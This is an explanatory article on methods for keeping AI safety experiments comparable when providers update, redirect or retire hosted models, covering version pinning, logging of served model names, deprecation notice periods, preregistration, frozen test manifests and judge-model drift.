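# Keeping AI safety experiments comparable when the model changes: pinned versions, preregistration and mid-study substitution

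## What a comparison assumes about the model

Experiments in AI safety usually compare how an AI model behaves under different conditions. For example, researchers may test whether a warning in the instructions makes a chatbot refuse more dangerous requests, or whether a model cheats less after extra training. Many of these models run only on the computers of the company that offers them. Researchers use them through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. The company can change or withdraw such a model during a study.

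Take a small experiment. A team puts 200 harmful requests to a model and counts how often it helps; that share is the rate of harmful compliance. The team then adds a safety intervention, say a paragraph of instructions ahead of each request, and puts the same 200 requests again. Suppose compliance falls from 30% to 18%. The team would like to credit the twelve points to the paragraph, and it may do so only if nothing else changed between the two runs. If the company updated the model in between, the twelve points mix two effects. With R for the compliance rate:

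R(new, with) − R(old, without) = [R(new, with) − R(new, without)] + [R(new, without) − R(old, without)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the paragraph, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the update. The team cannot calculate either effect because both brackets contain R(new, without), a rate it never measured.

### What "the model" consists of

In the narrow sense a model is its weights, the numbers that training produced. An answer depends on a good deal more.

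| Component | Who can change it | Would the researcher notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider; for a downloaded model, whoever maintains the files | On a downloaded copy, yes, by comparing files. On a hosted model, only from an announcement or a changed name |
| Tokenizer (cuts text into the units the model reads) and chat template (marks who is speaking) | The provider, or the maintainer of the files | On a downloaded copy, yes, by comparing files. On a hosted model, perhaps from odd token counts |
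| Number precision (how many bits each number takes) | Whoever runs the model | Rarely on a hosted model |
| Serving software (groups requests and picks each next token) | Whoever runs the model, often through a routine update | Only on the researcher's own machine, and only with a record of versions |
| Hardware | Whoever runs the model, possibly from one request to the next | Not on a hosted model |
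| Hidden system prompt (the provider's own standing instructions) | The provider | No |
| Safety filters and routing (what blocks a request, and which server or model answers it) | The provider | Sometimes, from a refusal code or a notice |
| Harness (prompts, tools, token limits, retries and answer parsing) | The researcher, or the authors of the software that the researcher uses | Yes, with a record of the code |
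| Judge model (a second model that scores the answers) | The judge's provider | Only by checking the judge separately |

Researchers who run a downloaded model themselves can record most of these, although the same weights may still give slightly different outputs on different machines. With a hosted model, they depend on what the company discloses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a preprint, examined nine providers and seven companies that host other firms' models. None of the nine reveals in its API responses which route a request took, and only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, publishes the precision at which it serves each model. The same model name can also refer to different systems on different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

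Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells its customers that the weights behind a model name are fixed but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It expects such updates to cause only minor differences in behaviour, but faults can cause larger ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an error that began on 5 August 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, and an outside team with a few hundred test items would have had little chance of detecting it.

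Safety filters are a particular concern in a study of harmful requests, because those requests trigger them. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and an Opus model may answer a flagged request instead. In June 2026 the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, according to Omar, Barash and colleagues, who set out to count how often ordinary health questions triggered the switch. On Anthropic's API, the switch is an optional setting. Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports that setting and records which model produced each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. Without such a record, a compliance rate reported for Fable 5 may include Opus's answers without the researchers knowing. The safety paragraph in the example could also change how many requests the classifiers flag, so the mix of models might differ between conditions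 even if Anthropic changes nothing.

The model and harness are also less separate than they appear in the table. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations under names such as `gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare`, each of which pairs a model with a harness that OpenAI supplies, so testing one of these configurations means testing both.

### Names for versions, and two kinds of drift

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. Developers who publish weights put them in a repository, an online folder with a version history. A revision is an exact version of the files in that repository, identified by a commit hash (a long string of letters and digits). For closed models, the nearest equivalent is a snapshot, a dated version that the provider offers under its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a different version at any time. According to OpenAI's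 *Changelog*, for example, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. A name without a date is not necessarily an alias, since Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-6` has no date in its name but is a snapshot.

DeepSeek kept the alias `deepseek-chat` while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Responses usually also include a model name, called the served-model string. This string is worth logging, but the provider writes it, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the system behind it is the one in the published safety evaluation.

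*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a preprint on fairness audits, distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen behind an unchanged model name. In version drift, the provider serves the same model differently, as Anthropic did on 1 July 2026 when it redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the name comes to refer to another model, or to none. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` with `gemini-3.8-flash`, a redirect it announced in its changelog but does not indicate in the response. A researcher who sees only outputs can tell that the name now returns something different, but not whether the provider changed how it serves the model or silently replaced it.

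### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

Concern about drift became widespread in the summer of 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had become worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1. The results below come from the paper's revised version.

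| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| 100 sensitive questions: answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same 100 questions inside a jailbreak prompt: answered directly | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| 50 easy programming problems: output runs as it stands and passes | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
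| The same programs after removal of surrounding text: passes | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

Chance variation does not explain shifts of this size. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. A later preprint, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), describes these repeat runs as the closest published counterpart to its own null test, a comparison in which nothing has changed.

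*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on the first version of the paper, objected that the paper had measured changes in behaviour, which readers were mistaking for changes in capability. The clearest case is the programming result. In June GPT-4 had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, so the raw output failed to run. With the marks removed, its pass rate was eighteen points higher than the earlier version's. One parsing rule in the harness therefore determines whether GPT-4 appears to have got much worse or better at the task.

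The prime-number result is less clear. The first version of the paper tested only primes. When the essay's test added 500 composites, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite", which suggested that neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test, and the March version still scored 84.0%. The June version scored 51.1%, about what a model would get by answering "composite" every time. The disagreement over the March version may come from the choice of composites. The essay's had no factor below 30, while the revised paper drew at random from all composites in its range, many of them even numbers or multiples of five that a model can easily rule out.

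The objection matters less for safety research than it might seem, because a study of harmful compliance measures behaviour. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June, regardless of whether it could still have answered them. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that OpenAI conceded in July that performance on some tasks might have got worse, but that outside researchers could only speculate about the causes.

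### Three ways for a change to spoil a result

The effect of a model change on a comparison depends on when it happens. If it coincides with a change in condition, it biases the result. A team that had measured its baseline on GPT-4 in March 2023, then tested a safety instruction that had no effect in June, would have seen direct answers to Chen and colleagues' sensitive questions drop from 21% to 5%. Asking more questions would only have made the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a preprint, nearly had this problem. In May 2026, during data collection, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with a model named gpt-audio, so one collection phase ran on each. One set of scripted clips happened to run on both. Asked whether the speaker was over 13, the old model refused 94.0% of the time on those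 clips and the new one refused on all 924 attempts. The researchers could not rule out that the audio had never reached the new model.

If the change falls evenly across conditions because the team alternated them throughout, the comparison stays fair but measures an average over both versions. Suppose the safety paragraph cuts compliance by twenty points on the old version and does nothing on the new one, and each version answers half the requests. The team will report a ten-point effect, though neither version has an effect of that size. The result will also be noisier, because chance decides how many requests from each condition reach each version. In Anthropic's 2025 fault, routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. In a study of long conversations, the bad answers would therefore be clustered, and error bars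 calculated the usual way, as if answers were independent, would be too narrow.

The model may also change after a study ends but before someone reads it, so a sound comparison may no longer describe the current model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, compared its own October 2025 tests of ChatGPT-5 with results that the makers of the SpiralBench test had obtained in August. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, and by October helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by about as much. Different teams ran the two rounds, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap, although ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both. The tests referred to the model by a name that the provider can point at updated versions. Using a dated snapshot reduces this risk but does not remove it, since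 Facchini found a different pattern of bias under the same snapshot name after a year.

### The vocabulary of planning

Many of the defences against these failures are decisions that a team makes before it has data. One is the choice of estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, stated separately from the estimation method. In the example, the estimand might be the difference in harmful compliance with and without the paragraph, on these 200 requests, for one named snapshot. The same difference for whatever the alias returns in March would be a different estimand. If an update arrives in mid-March, the team can't finish estimating the first as planned. It can still estimate the second, though fewer readers will care about the answer.

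The evaluation universe is the complete, fixed list of items, conditions, settings and scorers from which a study's results may come. To preregister these choices, the team files a time-stamped page naming the requests, the model, the judge and the statistical test before sending its first request. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that such experiments need preregistration more than most because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, which makes it easy to try many set-ups and publish one. Her template includes the exact versions of both the model and the judge.

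Registration also separates confirmatory results from exploratory ones. If the team predicted that the paragraph would lower compliance overall, the test of that prediction is confirmatory. If someone notices afterwards that the whole drop came from requests about chemistry, that finding is exploratory and needs fresh data before anyone relies on it. The freeze is the point after which the registered files may change only by a recorded amendment. An amendment changes the plan before the affected data exist, as when a provider announces that it will retire the model next month and the team names a replacement right away. Any other departure from the plan is a deviation.

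When a team can't avoid replacing a model (or machine), it can do a bridging run, in which the old and the new one receive the same items under the same conditions. In the opening example, this would supply the missing R(new, without). The team also needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the study will treat as unimportant, such as three percentage points. The team has to set this margin before the bridging run, because afterwards it could always choose one wide enough to cover the difference it found.

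## Choosing the model and pinning its exact version

The team in the compliance experiment has to choose between a model whose weights it can download and one it can reach only through a company's API. Downloaded weights stay the same for as long as someone keeps the files, and the team decides when to change anything else in the setup. But most people use closed chatbots, which come with filters and hidden instructions that a downloaded model lacks, so a result on an open model may be a poor guide to what those people would see.

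The choice of model depends on the claim. If the team wants to know whether a safety paragraph can lower harmful compliance at all, an open model is better, because other researchers can repeat the test on the same weights years later. If the claim is about Claude or ChatGPT, the team needs the closed service and should check that the model it tests is the one the claim is about. OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, fifteen days after announcing it, but left the API unchanged. Anyone who tested GPT-4o through the API that spring was therefore testing a model that ChatGPT no longer offered. A team that can afford both may run the full comparison on an open model and a smaller one on a closed model.

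Researchers who rent an open model from a hosting company lose much of the permanence that public weights offer, because the company can withdraw the model. Facchini tested the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on Together AI's shared servers in September 2025. Together AI withdrew it from that service in May 2026, so Facchini could not repeat the test there a year later. A team with its own copy of the weights and enough hardware could have repeated it.

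### Pinning an open model

A branch name in a model repository, such as `main`, points to the version the maintainer uploaded last. A script that specifies only the model's name normally loads from `main`, so two colleagues who run it a month apart may load different files, for instance if the maintainer corrected the chat template in between. The script should therefore also specify a commit hash.

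After the download, the team should compute a SHA-256 hash of every weight file. This 64-character fingerprint changes if even one bit of the file changes, so it will reveal a damaged download or a mix-up between two copies, and it stays useful if the repository disappears. Maintainers can delete a repository or restrict access to it, so the team also needs its own copy of all the files. The team should check early whether the licence allows it to share that copy with people who want to repeat the study.

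The tokenizer and chat template usually come with the same commit, but some serving software lets the user override the template or supplies a default if the files contain none. A simple safeguard is to save the exact token sequence for a few requests and compare it after any change to the set-up. Precision needs its own entry because the software may convert the weights as it loads them, for example from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Vaccaro's preregistration template includes both the checkpoint hash and the quantization scheme (the method for storing weights in fewer bits).

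The last item is the serving software, with its version number and options. For example, Xu and Chen (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a preprint on automated searches for better prompts and settings, that they ran vLLM 0.30.0, an open-source serving program, with up to 32 requests at a time. They also used its batch-invariant mode, which is meant to stop an answer from depending on the other requests being processed with it.

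The version number mattered for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity, which its developers had tuned on the biology of ageing. A language model uses a large matrix at its input to turn each token into a vector, and another of the same size at its output to turn its final vector into a score for every possible next token. Some models save memory by using one matrix for both, which is called tying, and a line in the model's configuration file tells the software to do this. The Longevity checkpoint's configuration file specifies tying, but its weight files contain a separate output matrix with different numbers.

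Older versions of vLLM went by the configuration and discarded the stored output matrix without a warning. Version 0.30.0 loads it. With *h* for the model's final vector, *E* for the input matrix and *W* for the stored output matrix, the two versions compute the next-token scores as follows:

older vLLM: scores = *E h*  vLLM 0.30.0: scores = *W h*

Two teams with the same commit hash and file hashes could therefore have run different models. Neither would have noticed from the files, and the answers might still have looked sensible because only the last layer differed.

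The case comes from outside safety research, but safety researchers often fine-tune small models. Fine-tuning could turn one shared matrix into two different ones while leaving the old line in the configuration. After loading a checkpoint, a team can list the matrices in the files and confirm that the software used all of them. It can also compare next-token scores on a few prompts with those from a second program, although both programs may make the same mistake.

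### Requesting a closed model and checking what comes back

With a closed model the team has no files to hash, only names.

| Name | Example | What it offers a study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | `gemini-flash-latest` | Access to whatever the provider currently recommends | The provider can switch the model at any time |
| Dated snapshot | `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | The closest thing to a fixed version | The provider can retire it, or serve it differently |
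| Served-model string | The model name in each response | A record of what the provider reports having run | It shows only the changes that the provider chooses to report |

Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a study that used the alias from February to June would have mixed two models. Unless the team is studying the alias itself, it should request a snapshot and log, with every response, both the model name it requested and the one the API reported serving.

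Facchini did not store the served-model string in the first round of tests, in September 2025, and a year later had to reconstruct the versions from the collection code and the providers' billing records. For three of the four models, the token totals on the bills agreed with the study's records to within a few per cent. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so the code was the only evidence for the GPT-4.1 version. In later rounds, Facchini logged both the requested and served model names, and they matched on every call.

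A program can also act on the string. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a preprint that is not about safety, tested whether three closed models could work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds, such as one where force is proportional to velocity. Zhang pinned each model to an exact version string. After every API call, the runner (the program that sends the requests) compares the returned name with the pinned one and aborts if they differ. In outline:

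```
expected = "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14"
response = send(request, model = expected)
save(response)
if response.model != expected: stop the run
```

The unexpected response is saved before the run stops so that the team has it as evidence. The expected model name should come from a test call, since some providers return a longer name than the one requested, as OpenAI's redirect from `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol` suggests.

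Aborting suits Zhang's design because each trial has four stages, and the model's earlier answers become input to later stages. If the model changed partway through a trial, one model would be building on another's reasoning. Zhang ran only five trials per model in each world, so one mixed trial would have spoiled a fifth of that model's data in that world.

### The redirect of gemini-3.7-flash

The runner's check relies on the provider to report a change, and Google's redirect of October 2026 shows how it could fail. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August as a generally available model, not a preview. On 8 October, 56 days later, it deprecated the model and began routing its requests to `gemini-3.8-flash`. It also deprecated `gemini-3.5-flash`, whose requests now go to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Google's changelog contains no earlier warning of either redirect. In June, Google's *Gemini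 deprecations* still listed 3.5 Flash with no shutdown date. Google had also advertised an introductory price for 3.7 Flash until the end of December.

Neither name looked like an alias, so a careful researcher could easily have taken either one for a fixed version. According to Facchini, Google disclosed the change only in its documentation and not in the model's responses. If so, Zhang's runner would have kept running without detecting the change. Facchini bases this on the documents, not on a comparison of responses from before and after the switch. Even so, a team should not rely on the model name alone, and also needs someone to read the provider's changelog on every day of data collection. Facchini avoided the problem in the October round by requesting `gemini-3.8-flash` explicitly and never pooling its results with those of 3.7 Flash.

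The two models differ a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the new model scored 90.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and the old one scored 81.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the new model scored 45.4% and the old one 45.7%. A team that checked for changes using only exam questions would probably have missed the switch. These are Google's own figures, and they include no measure of harmful compliance.

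### What an identifier leaves open

Even a snapshot that the provider never redirects fixes only part of the system. Facchini found that four of six companies offer pinned model names, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name stays the same. That promise doesn't cover default settings or the routing and filters mentioned earlier. OpenAI tells customers that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Providers usually publish dates for retirements and redirects but not for these other changes, so a team can't look up afterwards whether one happened during its study and needs to run statistical tests during the experiment to detect them.

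The available settings can change with the API as well as with the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, which control randomness, as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026. That version returns an error if a request includes them. Google deprecated the same three settings in July. A plan that specifies "temperature 0" may therefore be impossible to carry out on a current model. Vaccaro recommends registering the API version and the date of access, which at least lets readers find out which settings were available.

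The log should also record the settings the team requested separately from those the provider applied. Zhang's protocol requests temperature 0, but where a provider does not offer that control, the runner still logs 0 while the model samples at its default. A reader could wrongly conclude that the answers involved as little randomness as possible. Settings the team leaves out are just as easy to misread. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's default reasoning effort as "high", while Facchini ran its successor, Fable 5.1, at "low". If both studies had left the field blank, the logs would not have shown which effort level applied, so it is safer to set every parameter the API accepts.

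According to Aesop Academy (2026), Anthropic's classifiers can cut off a request to Fable 5 partway through, as well as trigger the switch to an Opus model, and the API reports the cutoff in a field called `stop_reason`. The team should log that field and decide beforehand whether a block by the classifier counts as a refusal. If it does, the experiment measures the whole service that customers get. If the team drops blocked requests instead, the experiment measures the model only on requests that got past the filter, and the safety paragraph may change which requests those are. Approved customers can instead use Claude Mythos 5, which Aesop Academy describes as having the same capabilities without the classifiers.

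### How long a version will last

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its family of code-writing models then in beta, three days' notice that it would shut off access. Many academic studies had relied on these models. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through its research access programme. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks.

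To assess such promises, Facchini coded 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of five providers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. One person did the coding, with help from a language model, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The table combines Facchini's findings with the dates on the providers' pages.

| Company | Minimum notice it states | Notice it gave in 2026 |
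|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | `gpt-5-2025-08-07`: 6 months. `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 for models not yet generally available | `mistral-large-2411`: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Five models: 60 to 62 days |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | `gemini-2.0-flash`: about 3.5 months. `gemini-3.7-flash`: none |
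| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: Facchini found only the removal date |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice for two models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large, and found that OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's deprecation page confirms GPT-4.1's notice date of 14 October 2026 and shutdown date of 14 January 2027. It shows the same three months' notice for two GPT-4o snapshots and two smaller models. OpenAI's policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given.

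The providers' pages add two cases. Google announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March. That was eleven days' notice, less than the two weeks Facchini found in Google's documentation in October. Anthropic has given at least 60 days' notice for every retirement it has listed since 2024. That record is better than Facchini's two cases might suggest about the industry, though a promise of 60 days is much easier to keep than one of six months.

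None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can and do edit. In June, Google gave 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September, it announced that it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice, but only to customers who had already used them. Under that rule, the original team can finish its study, but a new team that wants to replicate it may not get access. Anthropic's documentation included a similar restriction on deprecated models in early 2026, but the company had removed it by November.

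For planning, the team can calculate the earliest date on which it might lose the model:

earliest loss = the later of (the provider's "not sooner than" date) and (today + minimum notice)

A team that starts on 16 November 2026 can count on Claude Haiku 4.5 for 60 days, until mid-January, because Anthropic's earliest retirement date for it, 15 October, has passed. The team can count on Fable 5.1 for more than nine months, until 1 September 2027. Google states no minimum notice for stable Gemini models, so the team has no guaranteed time with them. The team has to fit pilot runs, repeats after errors and any extra experiments that reviewers request into the guaranteed period, and those requests may come months after submission. If the study does not fit, the team can choose a newer model, or collect data for all conditions early, with more samples than the main analysis needs.

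A "not sooner than" date is best read as the likely retirement date. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on the date it had given, retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 a month after theirs, and has scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for two months after its date. The dates also depend on where the team buys access. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own schedules. For Fable 5, Google Cloud gives 8 June 2027 and Anthropic gives 9 June. OpenAI includes an optional `shutdown_date` field in its API's list of models, which a runner can check every morning.

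A model can become temporarily unavailable before its retirement date. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and according to Facchini it was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. Studies that fine-tune a closed model face further limits. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of that model, and from 6 January 2027 even its existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. After that date, a team that has trained a misbehaving version of an OpenAI model to study it will be unable to train another copy for comparison.

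Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models costs researchers access for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving its models' weights, which Facchini takes to mean for the lifetime of the company, and hopes to make past models available again "at some point". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Opus 3, retired in January 2026, as the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model. OpenAI's deprecation page doesn't mention preserving weights, but says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown. Neither company's policy gives outside researchers a right to use a retired model, so a team can't count on having access to one when planning a replication.

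### An example of a complete record

The table shows how the team might record two models for the compliance experiment, one open and one closed. The values are illustrative and the hashes are invented. "Not disclosed" is a valid entry, because readers can see from it which explanations for a later difference the team can't rule out. The judge model needs its own record.

| Field | Open model | Closed model |
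|---|---|---|
| Model and developer | Qwen3-14B, Alibaba | Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic |
| Where it runs | The team's own server | Anthropic's own API |
| Exact version | Commit `7c1e…` (all 40 characters in the log) | Requested name `claude-fable-5-1` |
| Identity check | SHA-256 of every weight file; all stored matrices loaded | Returned name must be `claude-fable-5-1`; the runner aborts on a mismatch |
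| Availability | Two private copies; licence allows sharing | Not sooner than 1 September 2027, checked on 16 November 2026 |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Same commit; token sequences saved for five requests | Not disclosed |
| Precision | 16-bit, no quantization | Not disclosed |
| Software | vLLM 0.30.0, batch-invariant mode, 32 requests at a time | API version 2026-10-21; version of the client library |
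| Hardware | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Not disclosed |
| Settings applied | Temperature 0, thinking off, 1,024 output tokens | Effort low, 1,024 output tokens; temperature not available |
| System prompt | None beyond the experimental paragraph | None from the team; provider's own not disclosed |
| Filters and fallback | None | Classifiers active, fallback to Opus off; `stop_reason` logged for every call |
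| Dates | First and last request, in UTC | First and last request, in UTC; changelog read daily |

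## Freezing the test items, prompts, tools and scoring

Two teams can get different scores for the same model because their test software is set up differently. In late 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on one model with the same style of prompt and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted the final answer and how many tokens it let the model write, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post by the physician David Gringras.

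The team in the compliance experiment therefore has to fix its whole evaluation universe as well as the model.

### Items, partitions and exclusions

The team reserves its 200 harmful requests as the test partition for the confirmatory result. It writes another 50 for a pilot, where it looks for bugs and settles the token limit, and 100 for a replication partition, which it runs after the freeze but before the test. Xu and Chen divided their items in a similar way, with 40% for an automated search for better prompts, 20% for replication and 40% for the test. Related items have to stay in the same partition. One of Xu and Chen's benchmarks had 14,720 rows about a much smaller number of people, so they split it by person. In the compliance experiment, the same rule applies to two phrasings of one request.

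The pilot is also the time to read the test items. In the preprint *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He later realised they were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. He added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the old questions as a control. Reading twenty of them before registration would probably have revealed the mistake.

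The exclusion rules need to cover empty answers, unreadable answers and answers from the wrong model, because how these are handled can reverse a result. In one of Gringras's comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro's safety score fell by 1.6 points if he counted unreadable answers as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points if he dropped them.

### Prompts, tools, limits and parser

The frozen prompt should be the exact text sent to the model, with every blank filled in, because the same template may produce different text after a library update. Xu and Chen hash this final text for each request. In their fourth study, they failed to commit those hashes before the first replication call, and they reported all of that study's results as descriptive.

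If the model can use tools, the team has to freeze those too. Agent experiments usually run in a container image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its programs. An image's tag can move to a newer build, much like a model alias, so the team should record the image's digest, a hash of its contents. The team can't freeze live websites, but it can often use saved copies instead.

Retries look like a technical detail but can change the estimate. Suppose the harness mistakes refusals for failed requests and sends each of them once more. If the two attempts are independent, the compliance rates in the example change as follows:

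without the paragraph: 1 − 0.70² = 51%, instead of 30%  
with the paragraph: 1 − 0.82² = 33%, instead of 18%

The apparent effect of the safety paragraph grows from 12 to 18 points. A safer rule is to retry only after a server error, up to a fixed number of times.

The parser, which extracts the answer from the response, needs checking as carefully as the model. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras's parser looked for a standalone capital letter, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. The gap between two frameworks was 48 points with this parser and 15 points once he restricted it to valid options. In the same test, the code that loaded a bias benchmark left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown" and the frameworks appeared to make the models far more biased. Gringras found both bugs by reading raw prompts and responses. A freeze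 would have preserved the bugs, so this reading has to happen during the pilot.

### The judge model

A judge model needs the same kind of record as the model under test, plus its prompt and the rule for turning its output into a label. If *p* is the true compliance rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)

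A judge with *s* = 95% and *f* = 2% would measure the fall from 30% to 18% as a fall from 29.9% to 18.7%, which is close enough. If the provider updates the judge between the two conditions and *f* rises to 7%, the second figure becomes 22.8%, and the measured effect shrinks from 11 points to 7.

Gringras used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for the only benchmark that needed one, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked a sample. The two agreed on 94.7% of 3,451 labels, so switching judges halfway through the study would have changed about one in nineteen of the later labels. When Gringras later rescored some failed judgements with the original judge, he also ran a drift control, and 98.3% of its 10,870 labels matched. That is reassuring, but a 1.7% disagreement is of the same order as the small effects in his study.

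Judges that agree on one task may not agree on the next. Zhang had two judges from different companies, each pinned to an exact version, score every answer. Zhang also preregistered a rule that a human would settle every disagreement if the judges disagreed on more than 25% of answers in one of the physics worlds. The judges' reliability differed between worlds.

A change of judge is easier to fix than a change of model, because a team that has saved every raw answer can rescore both conditions with one judge.

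### The manifest and the order of steps

A manifest lists every frozen file with its hash. For the compliance experiment it might look like this, with invented hashes:

| File | What it fixes | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| `items_pilot.jsonl` | 50 requests for debugging | `a41c…` |
| `items_replication.jsonl` | 100 requests | `09be…` |
| `items_test.jsonl` | 200 requests | `d7f2…` |
| `exclusions.md` | Treatment of empty, unreadable, blocked and misrouted answers | `5e80…` |
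| `prompts_sent.jsonl` | Full text of 700 requests: 350 items, with and without the safety paragraph | `c316…` |
| `run_config.json` | Token limit, sampling settings, time-outs, retries, order of requests | `2b9d…` |
| `environment.txt` | Digest of the container image, versions of all libraries | `f05a…` |
| `parser.py` | Extraction of the answer and of refusal codes | `81c7…` |
| `judge.json` | Judge's exact version, prompt, settings and labelling rule | `6ad4…` |
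| `analysis.py` | Exclusions, estimate, interval and equivalence margin | `e92b…` |
| `model_record.json` | The pinned model | `37f1…` |

The team then hashes the manifest itself. That single hash covers every file, and the team can publish it even if the harmful requests must stay private.

The order of the steps matters as much as the files:

1. Write the items and split them into partitions.
2. Run the pilot, read the raw prompts and answers, and correct the harness.
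3. Freeze the files and register the hash of the manifest with an outside service that adds its own date.
4. Generate all prompts without sending them, and check that they match the frozen text.
5. Run the replication partition.
6. If the team used those results to choose anything, such as one of several prompts, record the choice before the first test request.
7. Run the test partition, then apply the frozen scoring and analysis.

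Xu and Chen froze their first study at 06:53 UTC on 30 September 2026, when they had run 700 pilot items and none from the replication or test partitions. They disclose that the pilot had already shown them how often each setting produced a readable answer, which hinted at the direction of two hypotheses, and that they changed one set of primary endpoints twice before the freeze. A freeze keeps the test data from influencing the rules, but the people who write the rules have usually seen some evidence beforehand.

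After the freeze, Xu and Chen allowed only changes that left the requests, parsing, scoring and order of calls untouched. Each one needed a written note and a dry run that reproduced the recorded hashes. Any other change required a new registration.

### A lock that checks itself

Zhang built the freeze into the project's version-control system. Each of the three physics worlds has one specification file, which contains the predictions, the pass criteria for every stage, the exact prompts and the scripts that judge the answers. The file's header holds a SHA-256 hash of its content, and a git tag (a permanent label for one state of a project's files) marks the locked version. Before each commit, and again on the server for each commit and proposed merge, a program recomputes the hash. In outline:

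```
stored = hash written in the header
actual = sha256(the specification below the header)
if actual != stored: reject the commit
```

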